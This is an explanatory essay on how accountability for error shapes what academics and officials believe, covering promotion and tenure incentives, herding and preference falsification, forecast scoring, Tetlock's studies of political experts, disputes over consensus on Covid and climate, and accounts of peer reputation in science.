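# How accountability for being wrong shapes expert belief in academia and government

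## How experts are rewarded and what it means to be wrong

Academics and government officials are paid to judge such things as whether a drug works, whether inflation will fall or whether a foreign army will invade. Mostly, their peers and superiors decide how well they have done and award jobs, grants and promotions accordingly. A trader or bookmaker, by contrast, loses money on a bad judgement even if everyone admired it. Economists, psychologists and political scientists disagree about how this difference affects expert belief. Some hold that experts who face no penalty for their errors drift towards whatever beliefs help their careers and alliances. Others reply that a good reputation among peers is very valuable and that errors damage it. Other research suggests that penalties for error can make matters worse, because people who fear being wrong alone will go along with a mistaken consensus.

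Accountability, the term at the centre of the dispute, means expecting to answer to someone for one's judgements and to be rewarded or penalised for them. It covers several different things, which are easier to distinguish once we know how experts' careers work.

### What advances a career

Academics' careers depend on the judgment of other academics. Specialists read a paper before a journal accepts it (peer review), other specialists rank grant applications, and committees of professors decide on appointments. Lim, D'Ippoliti and colleagues (2025), in *Regional and institutional trends in assessment for academic promotion*, collected 532 policies on promotion to full professor from 121 countries and weighted them by each country's number of researchers. Research output is a criterion in 97% of the policies, teaching in 93% and funding in 79%. Numerical measures of research appear in 92%,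 and qualitative measures, such as a written account of the work's impact on society, in 77%. The number of publications is a criterion in 61%. Citations, the references that later papers make to a paper, are a criterion in only 33% of national policies and 26% of universities' own policies.

A promotion committee can count papers and grants without knowing whether the candidate's findings are true. Replication, which tests a published finding again with new data, is the direct way to find out, but it may happen years after the promotion or never. Counting papers also affects how researchers publish. *When promotion becomes a bounty on publications*, an article about Nepal's largest university, cites research linking rigid publication thresholds in South Asia to "salami slicing" (cutting one study into several papers) and honorary authorship.

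In the United States, the largest single judgement an academic faces is the tenure decision. A university employs a young academic for a fixed period and then either grants a job for life or ends the appointment. *Tenure and Research Trajectories* (Tripodi, Zheng et al., 2024) followed 12,611 faculty members for five years on either side of that decision. Their publication rate rose steeply and typically peaked the year before tenure. Afterwards it held steady in laboratory fields and fell in others, including economics, sociology and mathematics. About two-thirds of the academics took up at least one new topic after tenure, and their work became more novel, but a smaller share of their papers reached the most-cited 5% in their field. The prospect of a tenure decision therefore seems to affect what people work on. These results do not show whether it affects the truth of their conclusions,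 since citations measure peers' attention, which a wrong paper can also attract.

Officials depend more on their superiors, whose ratings of their work affect pay and promotion. In the United States, these ratings have barely distinguished between senior executives in the federal government. For 2023, about 96% received one of the top two grades out of five, and fewer than 0.5% fell below "Fully Successful", according to *Assuring Responsive and Accountable Federal Executive Management* (2025), a rule from the Office of Personnel Management (OPM). The rule also reports that 80% of executives at the Department of Veterans Affairs got one of the top two grades during the 2014 scandal over manipulated waiting times there. OPM argued that the government, unlike a company, has no profit motive to keep its appraisals meaningful, and gave itself the power to cap the share of high ratings. A union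 objected that such caps discourage creativity and risk-taking.

Blame matters too, though rating forms don't record it. Weaver (1986), in *The Politics of Blame Avoidance*, argued that politicians care more about escaping blame than about claiming credit, because voters feel losses more keenly than gains. Politicians therefore find scapegoats, pass difficult decisions to others, keep awkward questions off the agenda and switch to popular positions. Hood's *The Blame Game* examines how and why government officials also avoid blame when things go wrong. An adviser to such people has a reason to prefer advice that will be easy to defend later. Economists use the term "career concerns" for the general effect, in which people change what they do now because they want later employers, peers or superiors to think they are able. This happens in universities as much as in ministries.

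People have skin in the game when they bear a personal loss if their own judgement turns out wrong. A trader who buys a share at $100 and sells it at $90 loses $10, however good the reasoning was. A trader at a bank bears less of the loss, since most of the money is the bank's and a manager decides how a bad year affects the bonus. A bookmaker who offers odds of 4 to 1 on a horse with an even chance of winning will pay out $4 half the time and keep $1 the other half, an average loss of $1.50 on every dollar staked. A weather forecaster on a public salary loses nothing when it rains on a day forecast as dry, but learns of the error by evening and has another forecast to make the next day.

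### Stakes, feedback and audience

The weather forecaster's case helps separate stake from feedback. A stake is what a person loses by being wrong. Feedback is learning how a judgement turned out, whether or not the person stands to lose anything. A trader has both. An official who loses a post for embarrassing a minister, long before anyone can tell whether the advice was sound, has a stake but no feedback. In *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis*, Mellers, Stone and colleagues (2015), who scored more than 150,000 forecasts of world events, note that late, misleading or missing feedback restricts learning. If poor feedback is the main problem with expert judgement, fining experts for their errors would do little good unless they also learned sooner what the errors were.

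Accountability also depends on the audience, the people whom the expert has to satisfy. In *Structuring Accountability Systems in Organizations*, Tetlock and Mellers (2011) describe accountability as a question of who must answer to whom, for what, under which ground rules and with what consequences. Writing about intelligence analysts, they list ways in which audiences can differ. Analysts may or may not know the audience's views beforehand. The audience may or may not tolerate dissent, and it may care about the reasoning or only about who was right. Any of these differences can change what analysts say they think, or how they actually think. Those two effects look alike from outside, which makes much of the evidence on experts hard to interpret.

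Recent American reforms show that accountability to a superior is different from accountability for being wrong. In June 2026 President Trump made about 8,000 senior policy posts "at-will", which makes their holders far easier to remove. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) says the purpose is greater accountability to the American people and that political affiliation will play no part in removals. Global Government Forum's *Thousands of US federal employees moved to new employment terms* (2026) reported that these officials can no longer challenge a dismissal before the board that hears federal employees' appeals, and quoted a union president who expects staff to be afraid to report mismanagement. In July the personnel agency's director announced in a memorandum, *Issuance of Regulations on Performance Appraisal* (Kupor, 2026), that the government would extend its limits on ratings to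 ordinary federal staff, who may no longer contest a rating through grievance procedures. These changes raise the stakes for officials and give their superiors more power over them, but harsher consequences do not by themselves show whether an official's past advice was accurate.

Experts can be judged on whether their judgements proved accurate (outcome accountability) or on how they reached them, whatever the result (process accountability). Traders face outcome accountability in the market. Peer review mostly provides process accountability, since reviewers assess a study's methods and argument but seldom repeat it. American intelligence agencies also tend to focus on process. Under their 2007 standards, analysts are expected to describe how reliable their sources are, express uncertainty properly, separate evidence from assumptions and consider alternatives. The standards also include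 accuracy, with the caveat that it is sometimes difficult to establish.

Process rules and outcome rules can both backfire. Tetlock and Mellers point out that process rules can become ritual, with analysts spending their effort on looking rigorous. Outcome rules encourage gaming. When the food company H. J. Heinz paid its division managers a bonus only if earnings rose on the previous year, managers shifted the timing of shipments to produce steady growth. Analysts under a similar scheme might choose mostly easy questions, or claim that a failed forecast was "just off on timing".

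### Five reasons to sign

Suppose a committee of economists advising a finance ministry drafts a report predicting that inflation will be below 3% by December. One adviser has studied wage settlements, which suggest otherwise, but signs the report anyway. There are at least five explanations for this, and people often use the names for them interchangeably.

*Groupthink* is the psychologist Irving Janis's term for what happens when a cohesive group's drive for agreement overrides its appraisal of the alternatives. Janis, in *Group think*, described groups whose norms protect morale at the expense of critical thinking, and whose members stay loyal to a policy even when it is plainly working out badly. On this account the adviser likes the committee, feels part of it, and lets the wage figures drop. (Tests of the theory have given it mixed support.)

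In *reputational herding*, an adviser repeats what others say because being wrong alone harms one's reputation more than being wrong with others. *Herd Behavior and Investment* (Scharfstein and Stein, 1990) sets out the idea for company managers, who may copy one another's investments and ignore substantive information of their own. This copying is rational for the manager, though wasteful for society.

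In an *information cascade*, each person in a sequence is trying to get the answer right, but rationally ignores their own evidence because earlier choices outweigh it. Four colleagues have already supported the draft, and each presumably knew something, so the adviser treats the wage figures as one piece of evidence against four. However, the third and fourth colleagues may have reasoned the same way, in which case their agreement added no evidence.

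*Preference falsification*, a term from the economist Timur Kuran, means misrepresenting one's views in public because of social pressure. Perhaps the low forecast has become a sign of loyalty to the government's programme, and colleagues would shun anyone who questioned it.

In *reputation-driven belief*, the adviser sincerely believes the forecast because believing it brings standing or allies. The wage figures have come to seem like weak evidence to the adviser, who can explain why at length.

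A secret ballot, in which nobody could trace a vote, would sort some of these cases from others.

| | What the adviser thinks when signing | Vote in a secret ballot |
|---|---|---|
| Groupthink | Mostly agrees, with the doubt pushed aside | For the draft, unless the adviser was merely keeping quiet |
| Reputational herding | Still doubts it | Against |
| Information cascade | The committee is probably right, though the wage figures point the other way | For, if the vote follows the discussion; against, if it comes before anyone has spoken |
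| Preference falsification | Still doubts it | Against |
| Reputation-driven belief | Agrees | For |

The entry for groupthink is untidy because the theory itself is untidy. Janis counted self-censorship among its symptoms, but group members who don't voice their doubts still have them.

Where two explanations predict the same ballot result, other tests are needed. Suppose the inflation figure is due next week and the adviser is almost certain of being proved right. Someone who was herding would now speak up, since being right alone is excellent for a reputation. Someone falsifying a preference might well stay silent, because the colleagues object to the opinion itself and would still object after the figure came out. Among the explanations on which the adviser agrees with the draft, a cascade is the most fragile, because the adviser's doubt should return on learning that the first two speakers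 had relied on the same newspaper article. Groupthink ought to weaken with time away from the group and conversation with outsiders. Reputation-driven belief would survive both, but would be expected to shift if the adviser moved to an institution where the opposite view won friends. That makes it the hardest of the five to establish, especially since it is an accusation about why someone holds a belief, and the person accused will have sincere reasons to offer. A real committee could contain all five.

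### When a judgement counts as wrong

All this assumes that someone can tell whether the forecast failed. "Below 3% by December" is unusually easy to check. If the committee had written that inflation "should ease over the medium term", no inflation figure could have proved it wrong.

Even fairly precise claims can be hard to judge as right or wrong. Tetlock and Mellers give the example of a specialist who held in 1988 that the Soviet Union would break up within ten years but not within five. It broke up in 1991, so the specialist was wrong about the five years but much closer than the expert consensus of 1988. A warning can also lead people to prevent what it predicted. Before the year 2000, engineers feared that computers storing years as two digits would fail at the turn of the century. Organisations repaired their systems, little went wrong, and people still argue over whether the alarm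 was justified. A forecast of a policy's effects goes untested when the government chooses a different policy. And some experts defend an error as the right one to make, arguing that it is safer to overestimate an enemy than to underestimate one.

A good judgement can have a bad result. Betting at even odds that a die will not show a six is sound, but the bet loses one time in six. Judging people by the outcome of a single bet can therefore make a sensible but unlucky bettor look foolish, or a reckless one look wise. This is a large part of the case for process accountability.

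Probabilities offer a way through, provided that there are enough of them. Suppose that the adviser had put the chance of inflation below 3% at 75%, and so the chance of the alternative at 25%. The Brier score, named after the meteorologist Glenn Brier, is the squared distance between the stated probabilities and what happened, summed over both answers, with 1 standing for the answer that came true and 0 for the other. If inflation does fall below 3%, the score is

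(1 − 0.75)² + (0 − 0.25)² = 0.0625 + 0.0625 = 0.125.

Lower Brier scores are better. If a forecaster gives an event a 75% chance and it does not happen, the score is (0 − 0.75)² + (1 − 0.25)² = 1.125. A forecaster who is completely certain scores 0 when right and 2 when wrong, and one who says 50% scores 0.5 either way. (Some authors count only one of the two outcomes, which halves every figure.) The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, which means that forecasters expect their best score when they state the probability they actually believe.

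Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and frequencies. When a well-calibrated adviser gives events a 70% chance, about 70% of them happen. A person can be well calibrated while knowing very little. If half the events in a set occur, someone who answers 50% to every question is perfectly calibrated and scores 0.5 on each. A calibrated forecaster who knows enough to say 75% on those questions averages a better 0.375, because three-quarters of the answers score 0.125 and the rest score 1.125. This difference in knowledge shows only over many questions, since no single outcome can prove a 75% forecast wrong. A weather forecaster builds up a long enough record to judge within months, whereas an official may make only a handful of important judgements in a career, most of them without stating a probability.

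## The case that academics and officials rarely pay for being wrong

Experts who make few judgements and word them vaguely are hard to hold to account for mistakes. The American economist Thomas Sowell thinks hardly anyone tries to hold one large group of experts, intellectuals, to account. In *Intellectuals and Society* (2009), he defines intellectuals as people whose work begins and ends with ideas, which includes literary theorists and sociologists but not engineers or surgeons. The admiration of other engineers won't save the career of an engineer whose bridge falls down, but a literary theorist only has to interest other literary theorists, because no event outside the profession could show that the theory was wrong. One of Sowell's examples is the biologist Paul Ehrlich, who predicted in 1968 that hundreds of millions of people would starve to death in the 1970s. Famine on that scale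 never came, and Ehrlich still won prizes afterwards.

In *Public Intellectuals* (2001), Richard Posner, a federal judge and legal scholar, explained such careers in terms of supply and demand. He described professors who comment on public affairs as sellers in a market with almost no quality control. Few readers check old predictions, and a tenured professor who says something foolish on television keeps the same job and salary. Posner added that readers want entertainment and solidarity as well as information, with solidarity meaning the pleasure of hearing a distinguished person agree with them. A commentator who provides that pleasure will lose few readers over a failed prediction.

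Nassim Taleb, a former options trader, makes an angrier argument in *Skin in the Game* (2018). He describes how Robert Rubin, a former Treasury secretary, received more than $120 million from Citibank in the decade before the crash of 2008 and returned none of it when taxpayers rescued the bank. Taleb cares about incentives, but even more about selection. Crashes remove reckless pilots even if the pilots learn nothing, whereas people who recommend a disastrous war remain available to recommend another. On this argument, a profession full of honest, hard-working people can still fail to improve because it never loses the people with the worst judgment.

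The economist Roger Koppl puts less weight on punishment. In *Expert Failure* (2018), he defines an expert as anyone paid for an opinion, and argues that failure is most likely when a single expert or agency has a monopoly and also makes the decision, so the people affected have no second opinion and no choice. His best-known examples come from forensic science, where one police laboratory typically examines the evidence and no rival laboratory repeats the work. Koppl wants experts to compete, which could expose errors even if nobody lost a job over them.

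### The argument in steps

These writers disagree about remedies, but their complaints fit together into one argument:

1. Academics and officials who make a wrong judgement usually lose little by it.
2. Those who openly contradict their allies (colleagues, funders, superiors or a political camp) can lose a great deal.
3. People respond to both kinds of loss, whether or not they think about them.
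4. So what experts say drifts towards what their allies reward.
5. In time, what they sincerely believe drifts the same way.

Suppose a professor of public policy suspects that a popular housing subsidy will fail. The professor's opinion has perhaps a 1 in 1,000 chance of deciding whether the government adopts it, and if the subsidy fails, the professor's share of the wasted taxes will be $500. The expected personal cost of supporting it is therefore 50 cents. By opposing it, the professor might lose a seat on a commission or a friend. The subsidy could waste billions, but other people would bear nearly all of that loss.

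The argument also depends on audiences not insisting on accuracy, and some testimony suggests that they don't. In Cato Unbound's essay exchange *About this Issue* (2011), the economist Robin Hanson argued that universities select and reward academics for mastering difficult methods, and that students, patrons and journalists gain by associating with impressive people whether or not their forecasts come true. According to a story in the same exchange, Kenneth Arrow, later a Nobel laureate in economics, told his superiors as a young wartime statistician that the army's month-long weather forecasts were worthless. They replied that the commanding general knew this but needed the forecasts "for planning purposes".

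Allies often reward true beliefs. A chemist who denied that atoms exist would lose the respect of other chemists, and that pressure would do chemistry no harm. The argument predicts problems only where the beliefs that win approval differ from the true ones, which seems most likely on questions that divide political camps and take years to answer.

### From what experts say to what they believe

An expert could state the approved view in public while knowing in private that it is wrong, which is called preference falsification. The claim that experts' sincere beliefs also drift toward the approved view is stronger, and it needs a mechanism to explain how that happens.

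In *The Myth of the Rational Voter* (2007), the economist Bryan Caplan offered an explanation he called "rational irrationality". People find some beliefs more comfortable than others, and they indulge in them more when being wrong harms them less. A single vote almost never decides an election, so a voter can believe that tariffs enrich the country without becoming poorer as a result. The same voter is suspicious and careful when buying a used car. Caplan thinks people become less careful when little depends on their being right, without consciously working this out. He was writing about voters, but the professor with 50 cents at stake is in nearly the same position.

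In *Socially Adaptive Belief* (2021), the philosopher Dan Williams argues that a false belief can be worth holding if it wins us friends and rarely leads us to act against our own interests. Other people are good at guessing what we believe, and they reward or punish us for it. In this report's terms, such beliefs are reputation-driven. Williams argues that people don't simply pretend to hold them because pretending takes effort and risks exposure, whereas sincere believers argue more convincingly.

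Research on political alliances suggests which beliefs will win friends. In *Strange Bedfellows* (2023), David Pinsof, David Sears and Martie Haselton argue that political belief systems consist mostly of justifications for allies and accusations against rivals, rather than deductions from values. This would explain why opinions on taxation and climate so often go together, though neither implies the other. In an experiment reported in *Party over Policy* (2003), the psychologist Geoffrey Cohen showed students generous and harsh welfare policies. Liberals supported even the harsh policy when told that Democrats backed it, and conservatives supported even the generous one when told that Republicans did. The students denied that their party had influenced them, but expected it to influence others.

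The main objection is that people may not believe what they say. In *Partisan Bias in Factual Beliefs about Politics* (2015), John Bullock and colleagues offered Americans small payments for correct answers to factual questions, such as how unemployment had changed under a particular president. The gap between Democrats' and Republicans' answers shrank considerably. If a little money is enough to change an answer, the person probably never believed the first one and was showing loyalty to a party. Caplan could reply that holding on to a comfortable but wrong belief now meant missing out on money, so people took more care, as the theory predicts. The experiment doesn't settle which explanation is right, and its subjects were not experts who had spent twenty years defending a position in print.

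Another difficulty is that people can't believe things at will. Nobody could make themselves believe that Paris is in Spain, even for $1,000. But beliefs can drift without a deliberate choice if people read studies that contradict their views more critically than studies that support them.

The theory also applies to the people who argue for it. Books attacking experts have loyal readers, and their writers rarely lose much when they are wrong. The theory can still be true, but "they believe it because it suits them" is a poor way to settle any particular dispute, because each side can say it about the other.

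### Blame for acting and blame for waiting

Officials do face consequences for some errors. According to a May 2026 article on the economics website Econlib, they answer for harm that others can see and trace to them, but seldom for harm spread thinly over people who don't know its cause. The article calls this pattern "asymmetric accountability." For example, an airport screener who lets an attacker through faces ruin, while one who delays 10,000 harmless passengers hears some complaints.

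Drug approval shows how much this could matter. Suppose a reviewer at the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the American drug regulator, has an application for a heart drug. The drug has a 95% chance of being sound and saving 2,000 lives a year, and a 5% chance of having a hidden defect that would kill 4,000 people before anyone noticed. Another trial would show whether the drug has the defect, but it would take two years.

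| | Expected effect on patients over two years | Risk to the reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Approve now | 3,800 lives saved, 200 lost | A 1 in 20 chance of having approved a drug that killed 4,000 people |
| Ask for another trial | None saved, none killed by the drug | Almost none |

Approving the drug now would save 3,600 more lives than asking for the trial, but asking for the trial is better for the reviewer. The patients who die while waiting will have died of heart disease, and their families will not know that the drug might have saved them. After years of requesting further trials, a reviewer may well come to believe sincerely that such trials are always needed.

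The numbers are invented, though, and the *Econlib* article offers no data. One of its readers objected that some extra caution is justified because approving a dangerous drug also makes the public wary of similar drugs. The FDA reviewer Frances Kelsey became famous for caution that proved right. In the early 1960s she refused to approve thalidomide, a sedative that caused severe birth defects in thousands of children abroad, and President Kennedy gave her a medal. Americans could see from other countries what approval would have meant. The harm from delay can also become visible, as it did in 1988, when AIDS activists demonstrated outside the FDA's headquarters and the agency sped up its approval of drugs for life-threatening diseases.

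In *Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?* (2019), Leah Isakov, Andrew Lo and Vahid Montazerhodjat tried to measure the imbalance. By convention, a trial should have at most a 2.5% chance of passing a drug that doesn't work. They weighed the harm of approving an ineffective drug against the harm of rejecting an effective one, and calculated that the limit should be roughly 25% for pancreatic cancer, which is usually fatal and had no good treatment. For prostate cancer it should be under 2%, stricter than the convention. If fear of visible harm alone determined the standard, we would expect it to be too strict for both cancers.

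The bias isn't always towards caution. The *Econlib* article points out that politicians get immediate credit for spending, while the costs come later and nobody in particular is held responsible for them. The direction of the bias depends on which consequences people will see and whom they will connect with them.

### Tetlock's political experts

The best-known evidence that experts can be wrong for years and keep their standing comes from the psychologist Philip Tetlock, who collected experts' forecasts for about two decades and compared them with what happened. According to Tschoegl and Armstrong (2007), in *Review of Philip E. Tetlock, Expert political judgment*, Tetlock recruited 284 people whose work included commenting or advising on political and economic trends, and by 2003 they had made 82,361 forecasts. Tetlock and the journalist Dan Gardner, writing in Cato Unbound, give the total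 as about 28,000. The larger figure is about three times the smaller one, presumably because most questions had three possible answers and each needed its own probability.

Experts might be asked, for example, to estimate the chances that a country's growth would be below 1.75%, between 1.75% and 3.25%, or above 3.25%. The economics blogger Jason Collins writes in *Tetlock’s Expert Political Judgment* that the experts typically had a doctorate and averaged 12 years' experience, yet they barely beat a "chimp" that gave each answer a one-third chance. On average they did slightly worse than a rule that always predicted more of the same, and much worse than formal statistical models. Specialists were about as accurate as well-informed people from other fields. Berkeley undergraduates were far worse than either group, which popular accounts of the study tend to leave out. In the Knowledge at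 Wharton interview *Wharton's Philip Tetlock discusses his book, 'Expert Political Judgment'*, Tetlock said that events the experts gave a 90% chance happened about 70% of the time.

Tetlock divided the experts into "hedgehogs", who explain most things by one big idea, and "foxes", who draw on many ideas and qualify what they say, terms he took from an essay by Isaiah Berlin. Foxes were more accurate than hedgehogs, though less accurate than the statistical models. Hedgehogs seem to have the advantage on television, because a producer will pick a guest who is sure that Saudi Arabia is about to have a fundamentalist coup over one who thinks the most likely outcome is no great change.

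LeCompte's chapter-by-chapter summary, *Expert Political Judgment*, reports that the experts most prominent in the media tended to be the most overconfident. Louis Menand, in a review quoted in Scientific American's *Journalist Chris Mooney Is Wrong, Again, about “Experts”*, wrote that the better known the experts, the less reliable their guesses. This fits Posner's description of a market that rewards something other than accuracy, but a correlation can't show whether the media seek out overconfident people or make people overconfident. Either way, celebrated pundits have little reason to let anyone score their predictions. Gardner and Tetlock observe in Cato Unbound's *An Unpredicted Outcome of Our Exchange* (2011) that a bad score would damage a pundit's reputation, and that even a fairly good one would probably disappoint fans.

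Tetlock also went back to the experts after their forecasts had failed. LeCompte lists seven kinds of defence, including that an unforeseeable shock had intervened, that the prediction was right but early, and that it was the right mistake to make. In *Quantifying the Unquantifiable*, the first chapter of *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), Tetlock notes that when nobody found weapons of mass destruction in Iraq, some supporters of the war said the weapons would still turn up, and others said Iraq had moved them to Syria. A favourite defence was that the predicted event had nearly happened. *Close-call counterfactuals and belief-system defenses* (Tetlock, 1998) sums this up as "I was almost right". Collins notes that hardly any of the experts extended this excuse to rivals whose predictions had failed.

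These habits made it difficult to learn from mistakes. Bayes's theorem, the rule for revising probabilities from evidence, can be used to calculate how much experts should have changed their minds after each outcome, given the odds they had stated beforehand. When events went against them, foxes changed their minds 59% as much as they should have, and hedgehogs 19%. When events went their way, hedgehogs made 80% of the required change. Both groups also held unwelcome evidence to a higher standard than welcome evidence, which is how sincere beliefs could drift without deliberate self-deception.

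Whole political camps can misjudge events and still believe they were right. In Effective Altruism's *Fireside chat with Philip Tetlock*, Tetlock recalled that in the 1980s, liberal American experts feared President Reagan was driving the Soviet Union back towards Stalinism, while conservative experts thought it would never change. Neither camp foresaw Mikhail Gorbachev's reforms, but afterwards nearly everyone felt vindicated. Conservatives, for instance, said American pressure had forced the Soviets to change.

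The study shows that political experts forecast badly and excuse themselves afterwards, but it doesn't show that they would have done better if they had been penalized for errors. None of Tetlock's experts stood to lose anything, so there was no group with money or a job at risk to compare them with. Foxes and hedgehogs worked in much the same professions under much the same incentives, but they differed in how they thought. Some participants said that they had never been trying to be accurate, only to influence events or please reporters. Tetlock checked, and LeCompte reports that this motive had no relation to accuracy, which counts against the idea that experts forecast badly because they are trying to please an audience.

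The forecasts were also anonymous, so allies could not reward or punish experts for them. If experts had been making claims in public that they privately knew were wrong, they could have given more accurate answers here, but they didn't. This result is consistent with their sincere beliefs having drifted, but also with the questions being too hard. Gardner and Tetlock attribute much of the poor forecasting to the unpredictability of politics. They name weather forecasters and professional bridge players among the best-calibrated groups ever studied, and credit the weather forecasters' explicit predictions and quick feedback.

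Others think the test was unfair. Caplan, who admires the study, argued in *Tackling Tetlock* (Bet On It) that it left out questions experts would have found too easy, and with them much of what experts know and agree on. A specialist can do no better than chance at guessing next year's growth rate and still know that printing money causes hyperinflation. Bueno de Mesquita (2010) argued that expertise is an unusual stock of facts, and that nobody should have expected it to include skill at prediction. The economist John Cochrane objected in Cato Unbound that economists mostly study what a given policy would do, not what will happen next. Gardner and Tetlock answered that they had no evidence that experts are better at such conditional forecasts, which are also easier to excuse when they fail, since a forecaster can always say that the government never fully carried out the policy.

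### The Consensus Trap

Two fellows of Stanford's Hoover Institution made this case in October 2026. Steven Koonin, a physicist, was an under secretary of energy under President Obama, and Scott Atlas, a physician, advised President Trump during the pandemic. *Covid, Climate and the 'Consensus Trap'* (Koonin and Atlas, 2026) summarises a paper they wrote with Terrence Keeley on the financial crisis of 2008, the Covid lockdowns and the campaign for rapid cuts in carbon emissions. In all three, they argue, experts presented the output of untested models as fact, institutions that wanted to look authoritative ignored the uncertainty, and people treated dissent as misconduct. They say that the consensus was wrong each time and that those responsible kept their honours.

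The financial crisis is their strongest example. In 2005 the economist Raghuram Rajan warned central bankers that the financial system might fail, and Lawrence Summers, a former Treasury secretary, called the premise "slightly Luddite". After the crash Alan Greenspan, the former head of the Federal Reserve, admitted to "shocked disbelief" and largely kept his standing. Yet many of those who misjudged mortgages most badly were bankers, whose errors are supposed to cost them money. Taleb would say that bankers like Rubin had arranged to keep the gains and leave the losses to others.

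On Covid, Koonin and Atlas argue that data from the spring of 2020 already supported protecting the elderly and leaving most other people free, and that lockdowns did enormous damage. The Princeton political scientists Stephen Macedo and Frances Lee partly support them. Their book *In Covid's Wake* (2025), as quoted in the Claremont Review of Books, argues that American states with lighter restrictions did not do systematically worse. According to the Niskanen Center, Macedo and Lee also found that experts spoke of consensus in public while admitting in private that the evidence was limited.

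Critics dispute nearly every part of this. A letter in Princeton Alumni Weekly's *Politics, Policy and Public Health* calls Macedo and Lee's review of the science seriously flawed, and objects that they base the claim that lockdowns failed on a simple statistical analysis. Britain's official Covid inquiry concluded that its government had locked down too late. In *The Opinion Class*, the neurologist Jonathan Howard (2025) mocks the idea that the virus could have spread freely in 2020 and everything would have been fine. His *A Review of “In Covid’s Wake”* (2025) also accuses the people who wrote the Great Barrington Declaration, the best-known argument for targeted protection, of preventing honest debate by spreading false information.

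Whether dissenters were silenced is just as contested. Stanford's faculty senate censured Atlas, and the Civitas Institute describes how leading health officials wanted to discredit the declaration's authors as "fringe epidemiologists". But Science for the People's *The Politics of Scientific Consensus* points out that the declaration's supporters had an outsized voice and direct access to the president, partly through Atlas. Breaking with colleagues can harm an expert, but it can also win them powerful new allies. Jay Bhattacharya, who co-wrote the declaration, became director of the National Institutes of Health in 2025.

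On climate, Koonin and Atlas accept that greenhouse gases warm the planet, but they object to claims that catastrophe is inevitable without an energy transition and to promises that the transition would be painless. A German environment minister, for example, said the renewable energy surcharge would cost a household no more per month than a scoop of ice cream, but the surcharge rose more than tenfold. Some other researchers share part of their criticism. The climate researchers Zeke Hausfather and Glen Peters argued in *Nature* in 2020 that it was misleading to present the highest-emission scenario as business as usual. A climate-policy researcher writing in The New Atlantis agrees with Koonin that public accounts of the science often differ from what scientists think.

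The premise about policy is more disputed. Koonin argues in *The Factual Context for Climate and Energy Policy* that large and rapid cuts in emissions are unnecessary and could do more damage than climate change. But the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses the research for governments, reported in 2022 that most of the studies it reviewed found that the economic benefits of limiting warming to 2°C exceed the costs. When Koonin and four co-authors, including the climate scientist Judith Curry, wrote a sceptical assessment for the US Department of Energy in 2025, more than 85 researchers responded with a long, point-by-point critique. That response counts against the complaint that critics attacked Curry instead of debating her.

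If the IPCC is right about the costs and benefits, the experts in the climate case kept their honours because they were correct. Koonin and Atlas chose their three cases because they think the consensus failed in each, so the cases don't show how often consensus fails or how often dissenters are wrong. They also leave out that Rajan, whose warning Summers had dismissed, became governor of India's central bank in 2013.

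## The case that reputation among peers already punishes error

Defenders of peer reputation like stories such as Raghuram Rajan's, in which being right is eventually rewarded. They also think scientists who are wrong lose their colleagues' respect, and that this is enough punishment.

The American sociologist Robert Merton gave the classic account. In *The Normative Structure of Science* (1942), he described a norm of "organised scepticism", under which scientists withhold belief from a claim until they have examined the evidence, whoever makes it. Merton thought fraud was rare in science because scientists have to publish their results and rival experts then look for mistakes, not because scientists are more honest than other people. In *Priorities in Scientific Discovery* (1957), he argued that discoverers keep only the credit for being first, since anyone may use a published discovery.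 This helps explain why Newton and Leibniz fought so bitterly over who had invented calculus. Credit also gives scientists a reason to be right, because colleagues who try to build on a false discovery will find that it doesn't hold, and the discoverer should then lose the credit.

Michael Polanyi, a chemist who became a philosopher, argued in *The Republic of Science* (1962) that scientists can police even subjects that only a handful of people understand, without anyone understanding all of science. Scientists can judge work in the specialties next to their own, their neighbours can do the same, and these overlaps connect fields as distant as astronomy and medicine. Polanyi called this mutual control. If specialists in one field let their standards slip, scientists in neighbouring fields would notice and stop relying on them. An official who gives confidential advice has no such neighbours,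 and the neighbours of Sowell's literary theorists may have no better test of literary theories than the theorists themselves have.

Polanyi had been subject to this discipline himself. During the First World War he published a theory of how gases stick to solid surfaces, and leading scientists rejected it for years, though it turned out to be largely right. He defended them anyway, because he thought journals with no shared sense of what is plausible would fill with nonsense.

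### Why a prize sends some people the other way

Kitcher (1990), in *The Division of Cognitive Labor*, showed how scientists' ambition to impress their colleagues can keep them from all crowding into the most respectable line of research. He imagined chemists who want to find the structure of an important molecule. They can use X-ray photographs, which everyone agrees is the better bet, or build models by guesswork. If each chemist simply picks the better method, they all use X-rays, and if X-rays happen not to work on this molecule, nobody finds the structure.

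A prize can give a chemist a reason to try a less promising method. Suppose 12 chemists are looking for a structure, and the first to find it wins a prize. The X-ray method has a 60% chance of working and model-building has a 30% chance. At most one of them will work, and having more than one chemist use a method doesn't raise its chance of working. Everyone using the successful method is equally likely to be first. If all 12 use X-rays, each has a 5% chance of winning the prize (60% divided by 12). A chemist who switches to models has a 30% chance of winning it.

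| Chemists on X-rays | Chemists on models | Chance of the prize for each X-ray chemist | Chance for an X-ray chemist who switches | Chance that someone finds the structure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 0 | 5% | 30% | 60% |
| 11 | 1 | 5.5% | 15% | 90% |
| 10 | 2 | 6% | 10% | 90% |
| 9 | 3 | 6.7% | 7.5% | 90% |
| 8 | 4 | 7.5% | 6% | 90% |

The switching stops with eight chemists on the more promising method and four on the other, when everyone has a 7.5% chance and anyone who moved would do worse. Kitcher's general result, for methods that respond quickly to effort, is that if N people choose between methods with chances p₁ and p₂, about p₁N/(p₁ + p₂) of them settle on the first. Here that is 0.6 × 12/0.9 = 8. Nobody has changed their mind about which method is better, but four chemists work on the less promising one because it has fewer competitors. Their selfishness has raised the community's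 chance of success from 60% to 90%.

This doesn't always work. If model-building had no chance of success with fewer than three people, the first chemist to switch would give up a 5% chance for nothing, so all 12 would stay where they were. Kitcher's remedy is the laboratory director, who can move several people at once. Three chemists who moved together would have a 10% chance each. Viola (2015), in *Some remarks on the division of cognitive labor*, likewise argues that a good division of labour depends on institutions as well as individual ambition, and notes that moving scientists from one method to another is difficult in practice.

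In *The Role of the Priority Rule in Science* (2003), Michael Strevens asks why the first scientist to make a discovery should get all the credit when a rival may have been weeks away from it. He answers that society gains little from a second discovery of the same thing. He treats credit as a way to allocate researchers among programmes, and argues that rewarding only the first success therefore suits science well.

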